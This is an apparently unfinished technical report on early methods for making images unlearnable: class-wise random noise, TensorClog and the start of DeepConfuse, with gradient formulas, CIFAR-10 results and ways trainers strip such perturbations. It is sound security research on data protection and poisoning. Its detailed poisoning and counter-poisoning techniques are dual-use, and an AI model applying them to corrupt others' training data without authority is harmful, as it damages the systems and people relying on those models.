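# Four early ways to make images unusable for training: random noise, TensorClog, DeepConfuse and gradient alignment

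## The task: releasing images that people can view but networks cannot learn from

Image classifiers learn from large collections of labelled pictures. Automated programs collect many of these pictures from the web without asking the owners. Since about 2019, researchers have looked for ways to publish pictures that people can view normally but neural networks learn nothing useful from. The owner adds a faint pattern to each picture before release, and a network trained on the altered pictures then does badly on unaltered ones. Altering training data to lower a model's overall accuracy is called availability poisoning. Four early methods are plain random noise, TensorClog and DeepConfuse (both 2019), and gradient alignment (2021).

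NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates availability poisoning from targeted poisoning, which changes a model's predictions on only a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify images that carry a particular trigger but leaves its accuracy on ordinary images intact. Huang, Ma and colleagues point out in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) that backdoor attacks therefore do nothing to protect data.

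The researchers have different data owners in mind. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) introduced gradient alignment in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, which they wrote with social media companies in mind. Such a company displays its users' photos openly and trains its own models on them, but does not want a competitor to match those models by scraping the site. Huang and colleagues start from private individuals, whose selfies may end up in a commercial training set but still have to look good as profile pictures. In *Learning to Confuse*, the DeepConfuse paper, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) mention a party that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research, but does not want the recipient to build a model that works on real data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* that the technique could also be used anti-competitively.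 The social media case is already fairly close to that, since the company protects its own advantage using photos that came from its users.

### The two parties

In this report, the protector is the party that alters the images, and the trainer is the party that trains a network on them without permission. The papers use other names, which can be misleading because the technique grew out of research on attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) call the protector the "poisoner" and the trainer the "victim", although the trainer is the one taking the data.

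In the setting Huang and colleagues describe, the protector has full access to the images that need protecting, but cannot interfere with training or modify the images after release. The labels stay correct, so a picture of a dog is still labelled "dog". The trainer chooses everything else, including the network, its starting weights, the training recipe, and any processing of the images beforehand. A trainer who suspects a protective pattern can compress or restore the images, or use adversarial training, which re-perturbs the images at every step so that the network learns to ignore small pixel changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, that most protections have been tested only against opponents who do little or nothing to adapt. A low accuracy figure in this literature therefore usually comes from a test in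 which the trainer did not try to defeat the protection.

What the protector knows about the trainer's plans matters too, and the usual labels for this come from computer security.

- **White-box:** the protector knows the trainer's model and its weights. This is realistic mainly when the trainer reuses a published network and keeps its weights fixed.
- **Grey-box:** the protector knows the architecture and the training recipe, but not the random starting weights or the order in which the images arrive. This is how Fowl and colleagues use the term for gradient alignment. NIST defines it more loosely, as anything between the two extremes.
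- **Black-box:** the protector knows neither the model nor the recipe.

Without white-box knowledge, the protector computes the pattern on a surrogate model, a network of the protector's own, and relies on the pattern also harming other networks, which researchers call transfer. When the aim is to attack a system, a white-box test is the informative worst case. Zhang and colleagues observe that for protection the black-box level is the demanding one, because an owner can rarely inspect the service that will process the image. When the aim is to prevent training, the trainer's network may not even exist yet when the protector has to choose the pattern.

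Most of the experiments also assume that the protector perturbs the entire training set. This is realistic for a company that hosts all the photos, but not for a private individual, whose selfies are a tiny part of any scraped collection, so Huang and colleagues assume that the protector controls only a portion of the data. A trainer who also has clean images can learn from those. Fowl and colleagues tested such mixtures with adversarial poisoning, a later method that uses ordinary adversarial examples as the protected data, and found that models trained on them did about as well as models trained on the clean images alone. An individual may only want their own images to contribute nothing, but the trainer still ends up with a working network.

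### How a network learns, and how a protector computes a pattern

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each possible class. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a labelled image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

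The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute it, working backwards from the loss through the layers of the network. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, draws a small random batch of images, computes the gradient of their loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

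$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta), y)$$

Here $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. Training repeats this update thousands of times.

A protector can turn the same machinery on the image. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and change the pixels instead. Projected gradient descent does this under a limit on the total change. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, each step is

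$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x' - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(F(x';\theta), y))\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any value that is too far from the original image back within the allowed range. The minus sign makes the update lower the loss, and changing it to a plus sign raises the loss instead, which produces an ordinary adversarial example, an image altered so that a trained network misclassifies it. A protector can also replace the loss with another quantity, and this choice accounts for much of the difference between methods.

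### The bound, the benchmark and the measure

The projection step enforces a bound, ε, on how much any pixel value may change. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. The usual bound is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%, so a stored value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This is an ℓ∞ bound, which limits the size of each change but not how many values change, so a pattern may shift every number in the image by the full 8 units. Feng and colleagues set ε to 0.032, or about 8/255, for their main experiments on small colour photographs.

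Huang and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible, citing earlier work on adversarial examples. Fowl and colleagues are a little more careful in the gradient alignment paper, suggesting that photos uploaded by users may need further constraints on visibility. They find that such constraints weaken the protection. It seems safest to treat 8/255 as a convention for comparing methods, since it does not guarantee that nobody will notice the changes.

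The standard dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The standard network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier from 2015 that is small enough to train many times. The protector often uses it as the surrogate, and the experimenter, acting as the trainer, often trains a fresh copy on the perturbed images.

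The score is clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the trainer's network classifies correctly. Several papers call it validation accuracy. A lower score means stronger protection. Trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 reaches 93% to 95%, depending on the recipe. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so a score near 10% means the network has learned nothing useful about real photographs. Scores can fall below 10% because a network can be wrong more consistently than random guessing. Fowl and colleagues report some such scores for adversarial poisoning.

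### The two-level problem

DeepConfuse and gradient alignment start from the same formal statement of what the protector wants. Write $\delta_i$ for the perturbation added to training image $x_i$. The protector looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

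The second line describes the trainer, who finds the weights $\theta(\delta)$ that minimize the loss on the perturbed images. The first line describes the protector, who chooses, from all perturbations within the bound, the ones for which those weights give the largest average loss on clean images from the same source, $\mathcal{D}$. The protector cannot see the images on which the trainer's network will eventually run, so in practice both methods use the clean training images as a stand-in. DeepConfuse generates the perturbations with a second network, so it searches over that network's weights instead of over each $\delta_i$ separately.

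The images in the first line are clean, so the perturbations $\delta$ affect their loss only by changing the weights that training produces. This makes the problem much harder than finding an adversarial example, where the weights are fixed and a single round of backpropagation gives the direction to move each pixel.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes early attacks on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, for which the attacker can solve the trainer's half of the problem exactly. Deep networks have no such exact solution. Changing one pixel in one training image alters the first update that uses the image and, through the weights, every later update. To learn how that pixel affects the final loss on clean images, the protector would have to run the whole training and then backpropagate through all of it. With batches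 of 128 images, 50 passes over CIFAR-10 take about 19,500 updates. All this computation yields one step in optimizing some 150 million pixel values. Because that step changes the perturbations, and therefore the training, the protector would have to repeat the whole calculation for the next step.

Both papers by Fowl and colleagues call the direct solution intractable for this reason. Researchers had tried to shorten the calculation. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 method that backpropagated through several training steps, but it handled only one poisoned example at a time and only on a single-layer network. MetaPoison, from 2020, worked on realistic networks by combining models at different stages of training, but it needed many GPUs and was designed for targeted poisoning.

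Part of the problem can no longer be called intractable. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that computes the exact gradient through a complete training run. According to the paper, the naive calculation would need terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, because it keeps every intermediate result. REPLAY stores a few snapshots of training and re-runs the stretches between them when it needs the rest, which requires the computation of several extra runs.

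A second obstacle was that, for ordinary training recipes, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless as a guide, because tiny changes to the data affected training erratically. Engstrom and colleagues had to redesign the network and its training to behave more smoothly. They then cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of the training images. When they inserted the same altered images into a standard training recipe, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. These are strong results for so few images, but the task was different because the altered images only had to be valid images, and the changes did not have to be faint. The paper lists protection against unauthorised training as a possible use but does not test it. Even an exact gradient gives only a good direction for the next step, which is far from finding the best possible pattern.

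None of this was available in 2019 or 2021, so each of the early methods replaces the full problem with one that takes less computation. Random noise skips the optimisation. TensorClog drops the first line and tries to make the training gradients vanish, while DeepConfuse keeps both lines but accounts for only the next weight update at each step. Gradient alignment takes a single network already trained on clean images and chooses perturbations whose gradient at that network's weights would push them towards wrong answers.

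## Random noise: the control, and the one form of it that works

Suppose a protector computes a pattern and adds it to every image, and a network trained on the result does badly on clean photographs. The computation may be responsible, but any disturbance of the same size might have done the same damage. Researchers test random noise to separate these two explanations. They replace the computed values with random ones, keep the bound and the training recipe as they were, and credit the method only with the damage beyond what the noise causes. (A trainer can also add random noise, to drown out a protective pattern, but that is a countermeasure and not a control.)

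### Noise at full strength

Fowl and colleagues ran this control for gradient alignment. Their computed patterns tended to change most pixel values by the maximum allowed, so the researchers also set every value of the random noise to the maximum, either 8/255 up or 8/255 down, and kept the noise fixed. ResNet-18's clean test accuracy fell from 93.16% to 90.52%. Each figure has a standard error of only 0.08 points, so the noise does some harm, but a network that still classifies nine in ten photographs correctly is usable.

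Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, found an even smaller drop in accuracy. Random noise lowered their ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 94.11%, while nine deliberately designed patterns lowered it to between 10% and 24%. The two controls don't necessarily conflict, because the training recipes differ and the strength of the noise also matters. Noise spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255 has, on average, only a third of the squared size of noise at those limits, so it is much weaker.

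The control also counts against the idea that protective patterns work only by making images statistically unlike natural photographs, leaving a network trained on them unprepared for real ones. In their paper on adversarial poisoning, Fowl and colleagues object that random noise also makes images less like natural photographs, yet networks trained on noisy images do well on clean ones.

### One pattern per image, or one per class

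A protector can draw random noise separately for each image (a sample-wise perturbation) or once for each class (a class-wise perturbation). With class-wise noise, all 5,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 training set get the same pattern and all 5,000 ship images get another.

Huang and colleagues tested sample-wise and class-wise random noise to compare with their own error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss so that the network has little left to learn. They drew each value uniformly from the range between −ε and ε, perturbed the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and trained ResNet-18 for 60 epochs (passes through the training images). The sample-wise noise had little effect. The class-wise noise stopped useful learning after about epoch 15, which they found surprising.

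Both versions add the same amount of noise to each image and differ only in whether images share a noise pattern. The class-wise version also takes little computation, because the protector only generates ten patterns of 3,072 values, or 30,720 random numbers, and needs no surrogate model or gradients. With full-strength values of ±8/255, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) measured a final accuracy of 10.03% in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, about what random guessing would give.

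An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives fairly direct evidence that the network has learned the noise. They added the pattern of a different class to clean test images, for example the ship pattern to a picture of a cat. When at least 80% of the training images had carried class-wise random noise, the network assigned roughly three-quarters or more of these test images to the class of the added pattern.

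### Why a shared pattern stands out

A simple detector shows how much information a shared pattern offers. Put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and take a full-strength pattern $\delta$ in which every value is 8/255 or −8/255. Multiply each value in an image by the corresponding value in the pattern, and add up the products. This is a matched filter, a standard way of finding a known signal in noisy data. If the image contains the pattern, the signs agree at every position, and the pattern contributes

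$$\sum_{j=1}^{3072}\delta_j^2 = 3072 \times \left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 3.0$$

The photograph underneath contributes too, but its products have mixed signs and largely cancel. Suppose that pixel values vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.25, and treat them as independent of one another. The photograph's contribution then varies from image to image with a standard deviation of

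$$0.25 \times \frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.43$$

The pattern therefore stands out by about seven standard deviations. Each pixel changes by only 3%, but all 3,072 changes push the filter's output in the same direction, so their combined effect is easy to detect. The patterns of other classes hardly affect the filter. Two random patterns agree in sign at only about half the positions, so their products mostly cancel and add up to about 0.05 in either direction.

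The figure of seven is only an illustration, because it assumes that pixels are independent, and neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar values. But a matched filter is a kind of linear classifier, which only weights the pixel values and adds them up, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested linear classifiers on real photographs in a 2023 paper. A linear classifier fitted 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images with class-wise random noise, compared with about 54% of the clean images.

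The protector draws sample-wise noise separately for each image and without regard to the label, so the noise carries no information about it. A filter matched to one image's noise responds only to that image. A network can still memorise individual images, but anything it learns that holds across a whole class has to come from the photographs. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the labels during training but does not carry over to test data, and a class-wise random pattern is about the simplest example.

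The arithmetic also suggests strength should matter a lot. The number of standard deviations is the length of the pattern (the square root of the sum of its squared values) divided by 0.25. Full-strength noise has a length of 1.74, which gives about seven standard deviations. The evenly drawn noise Huang and colleagues used has a length of about 1.0, which gives about four.

In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested class-wise noise from a bell-shaped distribution at two lengths. ResNet-18 reached 18.45% accuracy with noise of length 1.0 and 93.76% with noise of length 0.5, which is about the same as with clean images. In the simplified calculation, picking the class whose filter responds most strongly would be right about 98% of the time at length 1.0 and about two-thirds of the time at length 0.5. My best guess from these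 numbers is that the weaker pattern fails to identify the class of too many training images, so the network still has to learn from the photographs.

 

Length 1.0 also seems close to the point where protection fails. The noise that held ResNet-18 to 18.45% accuracy left VGG-19, an older image classifier, at 81.98% and the more recent EfficientNet at 86.89%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ResNet-18 reached 73.90%, compared with 75.30% when trained on clean images. Full-strength noise cut the CIFAR-100 figure to 1.30% in the 2023 experiments. A protector who relies on class-wise random noise should therefore use the full bound.

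### Stopping early

Even full-strength noise takes the network some time to learn. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on images with this noise for 100 epochs. Clean test accuracy peaked at 66.58% and ended at 11.64%. Trainers often save the network after each epoch and keep the version that does best on held-out images, which is called early stopping. The paper calls this a passive defence, because a trainer may do it without suspecting anyone has altered the images.

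I would qualify that in one respect.

The peak of 66.58% was measured on clean test images. Images held out from the scraped collection carry the same class-wise patterns as the training images, so the network will keep scoring well on them after it has stopped recognising clean photographs. The trainer therefore needs some clean labelled images to use early stopping. Even then, accuracy is more than 25 points lower than clean training data would have given.

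The network does learn useful features while training on the noise, but only in the first epochs, and further training degrades them. In the 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved the network after every epoch, froze everything except its final layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. The best saved version reached 66.79% accuracy, against 35.97% for a network with random weights.

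A protector can shorten this early window without computing anything, by using coarser random patterns. The 2022 paper on learning speed also tested these patterns, which divide the image into blocks and give each block a single random colour shift within the same bound. Every pattern in the table is class-wise.

| Blocks per image | Peak clean test accuracy | Final clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
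| 1 | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 4 | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| 64 | 33.21% | 13.00% |
| 128 | 44.26% | 12.22% |
| 1,024 (one per pixel) | 66.58% | 11.64% |

With four blocks, stopping training at the best moment roughly doubles the final accuracy but still gives under 25%, compared with about 67% for the finest pattern. Across all 25 perturbations in the study, those that lowered the training loss sooner also tended to have lower peak accuracy. The matched filter does not predict this, since its response to the pattern is 3.0 in every row, and large blocks are easier to confuse with the smooth areas of a photograph than fine grain is. How quickly a network learns a pattern is evidently a separate matter from how much information the pattern carries. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the blocks because convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, which scan an image with small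 filters, seem to be biased towards local features.

The single block probably fails because some classes have to share a tint. Each of its three colour values can only go up or down, which gives eight possible tints for ten classes.

### Exposure, and the need to know the classes

Sharing a pattern across a class makes it effective but also easy to expose. Yu and colleagues point out that a single leak can be enough for the trainer to clean every image that shares the pattern. If the trainer obtains the original of one protected cat picture, subtracting it from the released version gives the pattern added to all 5,000 cat pictures.

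The trainer may be able to estimate the pattern without a leak. The paper on autoregressive perturbations suggests averaging all the images of a class, which blurs the photographs together but preserves the pattern they share. In the simplified calculation, averaging 5,000 images shrinks the variation in each pixel from 0.25 to about 0.0035, far below the pattern's 0.031. But when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this in 2023 on two other kinds of shared pattern, the averages were blurry and still contained traces of the photographs. Subtracting them from the training images left accuracy at about 13%. The trainer cannot do the same subtraction on a new photograph, because its class is unknown, so the training and test images no longer match.

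A linear classifier finds the hidden patterns much better. The same researchers trained one on the protected images, and its weights resembled the patterns. They then removed each image's components along those ten sets of weights, which took out 10 of the 3,072 dimensions, and trained ResNet-18 on what remained. Accuracy rose from 10.03% to 90.37%. Training on clean images treated the same way gave 90.16%, so none of the protection was left.

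Class-wise noise also requires the protector to know the classes, which the trainer chooses. If the protector adds one pattern to all dog images and the trainer sorts dogs by breed, the pattern doesn't help distinguish a poodle from a terrier, so the network has to learn from the dogs' own features. Face recognition is an easier case because each class is a person, and people know which photos are of themselves.

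Class-wise random noise would work less well if many owners applied it separately. Huang and colleagues note that mixing more and more sets of class-wise noise eventually produces sample-wise noise, the form of random noise that does little. If every owner drew a private random pattern for cats, the noise across the collection would become more like this. Unprotected images also weaken the effect. In the autoregressive paper's experiments, leaving 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images clean brought accuracy back up to about 71%, compared with 75% for a network trained on those clean images alone.

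## TensorClog: making the training gradient vanish

TensorClog uses a network's gradients to find pixel changes that shrink the training gradient to almost zero. It therefore depends heavily on knowledge of the trainer's network, whereas class-wise random noise can be made without any.

Shen, Zhu and Ma (2019) designed *TensorClog* to protect users of internet services from providers who collect their data to train networks. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the intended use as a phone's gallery app that perturbs a picture just before its owner shares it on social media. Shen and colleagues expected networks trained on such pictures to be less accurate, which would make collecting them less worthwhile. They also wanted training to end at a higher loss, to prevent the network from "learning the privacy". Most later methods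 do not share this aim.

### What the protector computes

If all the gradients are close to zero, gradient descent hardly changes the network, whether or not it has learned anything. This happens by accident in some deep networks, where the gradient shrinks on its way back through the layers, and engineers call it the vanishing gradient problem. TensorClog is an attempt to cause it on purpose. (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the gradients of one layer.)

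In outline, the protector looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes this sum small:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta),y)\big\| + \lambda\,D(x,\,x+\delta)$$

The first term is the length of the gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$ that the trainer will train. The second is a penalty $D$ that grows as the perturbed image looks less like the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

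The first term already contains a gradient, so reducing it takes a second derivative, as Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) point out in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*. The protector runs the image through the surrogate model, computes the gradient with respect to the weights and measures its length. It then backpropagates a second time to find how that length would change with each pixel value, adjusts the pixels and repeats the process.

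Keeping the weights fixed takes far less computation than solving the two-level problem. But no term in the sum measures accuracy on clean images, so the method relies on the assumption that a network that cannot train on the perturbed images will also fail on clean ones.

### Structural similarity

The penalty is based on the structural similarity index, or SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. It compares small patches of the two images. For patches $a$ and $b$ with average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

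$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat patches. They are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Identical patches score 1, and an image's score is the average over its patches.

A bound on pixel changes treats every part of a picture alike, although people notice grain in a clear sky sooner than in foliage. *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (2023) cites the poor match between pixel limits and perceived quality as a reason to optimise SSIM. SSIM takes the surroundings into account, so random noise of ±8/255 scores about 0.99 in a high-contrast patch (brightness standard deviation 0.25) but only about 0.63 in a nearly flat one (0.02).

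### One trainable layer on a frozen network

Shen and colleagues designed TensorClog mainly for transfer learning, in which the trainer reuses a network that someone else has trained. The trainer freezes most of the network and uses the frozen part as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers $h$, the features. The trainer then trains only a new last layer. Its weights form a table $W$ with one row per class, and the scores $Wh$ are converted into the probabilities $p$.

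The gradient has a simple form in this case. Write the label $y$ as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the scores is $p-y$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=(p-y)\,h^{\top},\qquad \|\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\|=\|p-y\|\cdot\|h\|$$

A new last layer typically starts with roughly equal probabilities. With ten classes, $p-y$ is then −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the other nine, and its length is

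$$\sqrt{0.9^2+9\times0.1^2}\approx0.95$$

For a single image, the protector can therefore make the gradient small only by shrinking the features or by bringing the prediction closer to the label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the difference between the prediction and the label falls to about 0.01. But the loss also falls to about 0.01, whereas Shen and colleagues wanted a high training loss.

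Shrinking the features does no lasting damage by itself. Suppose the protector makes every feature ten times smaller. The gradient at the starting weights also becomes about ten times smaller, but weights ten times as large would give the same predictions as before. The trainer can still reach the same training loss with a step size 100 times as large, or with about 100 times as many steps, because the weights have ten times as far to go and each step is a tenth as long. Popular training methods such as Adam rescale their steps according to the size of recent gradients, which removes much of this delay. The resulting network also works on clean photographs. Their features are ten times larger than those it trained on, which multiplies all the scores by ten, so the same class still scores highest.

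Training averages the gradient over many images, which opens another possibility, since the contributions of different images can cancel. If all ten classes are equally common and all predictions are equal, the average gradient for the row of class $k$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\big(\bar h-\bar h_k\big)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average feature list over all images and $\bar h_k$ the average within the class. This is zero for every class only if all the classes have the same average features. The loss of a single trainable layer is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, so a point where the average gradient is exactly zero is already the lowest point. Training would be stuck at a loss of 2.3, which is the loss of blind guessing among ten classes.

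That would protect the images, but it is hard to achieve with a faint pattern. A pre-trained extractor is useful because it gives cats and ships different features, and the protector would have to remove those differences. Merely making the gradient small doesn't guarantee protection. The minimum loss may be just as low as before and only further from the starting weights, as with the shrunken features, and the gradient can grow again once the weights begin to move.

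### The original results

On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues report that TensorClog raised the final training loss by 300% and the test error by 272%, with an SSIM of 0.9905. These sound like very large effects, but they are relative increases, and what they mean depends on where the network started. An increase of 272% multiplies the error by 3.72:

| Test error with clean training images | Test error after a 272% increase | Clean test accuracy after the increase |
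|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.6% | 81.4% |
| 10% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 25.6% |

The network is still useful in the first row but nearly useless in the last. The starting error can't have been above about 27%, because the resulting error would then exceed 100%. Goldblum and colleagues call the method "only mildly successful" even when the extractor is known and frozen, which fits the upper rows better than the last.

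The training loss has the same problem. Quadrupling it from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the typical probability given to the correct class only from 95% to 82%, but quadrupling it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers that probability from 61% to 14%, which is close to blind guessing.

An SSIM of 0.9905 is high, but it doesn't translate directly into a bound. It corresponds to random noise of about 9/255 in the high-contrast patch described above, and about 4/255 in a patch with a standard deviation of 0.1. Liu and colleagues used TensorClog's published code to make CIFAR-10 perturbations with a bound of 26/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. If the reported SSIM comes from similar perturbations, most pixel values probably moved by much less than the limit. Even so, a comparison at 8/255 rules out the larger changes the code allows, and Liu and colleagues note that TensorClog is known to work poorly under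 such small bounds.

### What the protector has to know

According to Ramirez and colleagues, TensorClog's effectiveness depends strongly on five pieces of information:

- the images and labels on which the trainer will train
- the architecture of the network
- its pre-trained weights
- the function that generates the starting weights of the new layer
- the actual starting values of those weights

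A protector with all five has white-box knowledge. Ramirez and colleagues call every other case black-box, although a protector who lacks only the last item would usually count as grey-box. They write that the effectiveness "declines drastically" in these cases. Shen and colleagues tested several cases of limited information, as well as transfer from models pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

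Goldblum and colleagues observe that most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models, so a protector can often guess the architecture and the pre-trained weights, or prepare for several candidates. The starting values are much harder to guess because the trainer's software normally draws them at random when training begins, which may be months after the pictures went online.

Any dependence on the starting values seems like a bad sign for the method. Because the loss of the last layer is convex, a trainer who continues for long enough reaches the same minimum loss from any starting point. A perturbation that works only for particular starting values therefore affects the early part of training, and a trainer can overcome it by training for longer. Perturbations that remove the differences between the classes' features would not have this weakness, because they would depend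 only on the extractor.

Even a protector who knows the extractor may find it hard to control the features by changing pixels. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) compares attacks that set the features directly with attacks that have to produce images with those features. In a test with vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, clean accuracy was 98.90%. Setting the features directly lowered it by about 46.5 points, even with only 3% as many poisoned samples as training images. Producing actual images lowered it by 6.3 points with the same number of poisoned samples, and by 19.3 points with as many poisoned samples as training images. TensorClog has a different objective from these attacks, but it faces the same difficulty of controlling features through pixels.

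### Training from scratch

In 2021 Fowl and colleagues tested TensorClog on networks trained entirely from random starting weights. ResNet-18's clean test accuracy fell from 93.16% to 84.24%, with a standard error of 0.17 points. Random noise at full strength alone lowered it to 90.52%, so TensorClog's computed pattern accounts for about 6 of the 9 points lost. In the original paper's terms, the test error rose by 130%, but even after this large relative increase the network still classified more than five in six photographs correctly.

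The 84.24% figure comes from a test of TensorClog's objective, not of the complete original method. Fowl and colleagues put that objective into the procedure they had built for gradient alignment, which they say makes the comparison fair. This procedure computes perturbations on a ResNet-18 already trained on clean images, normally with 240 optimisation steps from each of eight random starting patterns, under the 8/255 bound. It then trains a new ResNet-18 from scratch. The comparison is fair in that every method gets the same bound, network and recipe, but it removes the known, frozen extractor that Shen and colleagues designed TensorClog for.

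The trained surrogate may have made things worse. After training, a network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly and with high confidence, so $p-y$ is close to zero before the protector changes any pixels. The objective therefore starts near its minimum and provides little information about which changes would harm a network with different starting weights. Every layer of the trainer's new network also changes during training, so even a large effect on the surrogate's features may not carry over to it.

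Liu and colleagues reran Fowl and colleagues' code in 2023 and found an even smaller effect at 8/255, a drop in accuracy from 94.68% to 88.70%. They also trained other networks on images made with the original TensorClog code and the larger bound of 26/255. ResNet-34 reached 87.71%, VGG-19 85.47%, and DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 about 78% each. Fowl and colleagues had measured 91% to 94% for the last three networks on clean images, with a different training recipe. The larger bound helps against some networks, but all four remain usable.

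TensorClog looks much better in one of their experiments, where they perturbed only the automobiles in CIFAR-10, again at 26/255, and left the other nine classes clean. The trained network then recognised just 0.5% of clean test automobiles. It had probably learned to identify automobiles by the perturbation, since only automobiles had one in the training set, and so it assigned clean automobiles to other classes. Several methods with quite different objectives also brought this figure below 5%, so the result is weak evidence that TensorClog works by making gradients vanish.

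### Stopping at a high loss or a low one

The gradient also vanishes under many later methods, but when the training loss is low instead of high. With error-minimising noise, for example, the training loss falls to near zero, so $p-y$ is near zero too. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) states the usual aim as a high test loss after training, without requiring a high training loss. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) concludes from learning curves that networks trained on such images learn the added noise instead of the pictures.

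When a protector can change each image only slightly, making the training loss low is much easier than keeping it high. Keeping it high means hiding whatever in the photograph could predict its label, and a faint pattern leaves most of the photograph intact. A network trained from scratch can also memorise individual images, which lowers the training loss even when the images of a class have nothing in common. To make the loss fall, the protector only has to add a shortcut that is easier to learn than the photograph. A quickly falling loss also looks like successful training, so the trainer is less likely to suspect a problem than if the loss stayed high.

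If a protector could keep the training loss high, the network would presumably memorise less about the images, which would help privacy. A low loss could mean that the network learned the pattern, the person in the photograph, or some of both.

TensorClog did not stop networks trained from scratch from fitting its images. Liu and colleagues tested networks on both perturbed and clean images. Networks trained on images from the eleven other methods in their study scored between 97% and 100% on images perturbed the same way, and most did badly on clean images. The network trained on TensorClog's images scored 93.79% on perturbed images and 87.86% on clean ones, so it had fitted the perturbed data fairly well and learned mostly from the photographs rather than from the perturbations.

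## DeepConfuse: an autoencoder that learns which pattern does most harm

DeepConfuse directly targets the trained network's performance on clean images, which TensorClog's objective does not measure. Feng and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations that raise a classifier's loss on clean images after it has learned from perturbed ones. Training the generator takes a long computation, but the protector can then use it to perturb further images quickly.

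### A network that outputs perturbations

The generator $g_\xi$, with weights $\xi$, takes an image and returns a perturbation of the same size. It is an encoder-decoder network, whose first half condenses the image into a smaller set of numbers and whose second half expands those numbers back to full size. An autoencoder is a network of this shape that is trained to reproduce its input, but DeepConfuse trains the generator to produce harmful perturbations instead. For CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues used a U-Net, a larger version with extra connections that carry fine detail straight from the first half to the second.

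The last layer enforces the bound. If $u$ is the raw output for one pixel value, the perturbation is

$$g_\xi(x)=\varepsilon\cdot\tanh(u)$$

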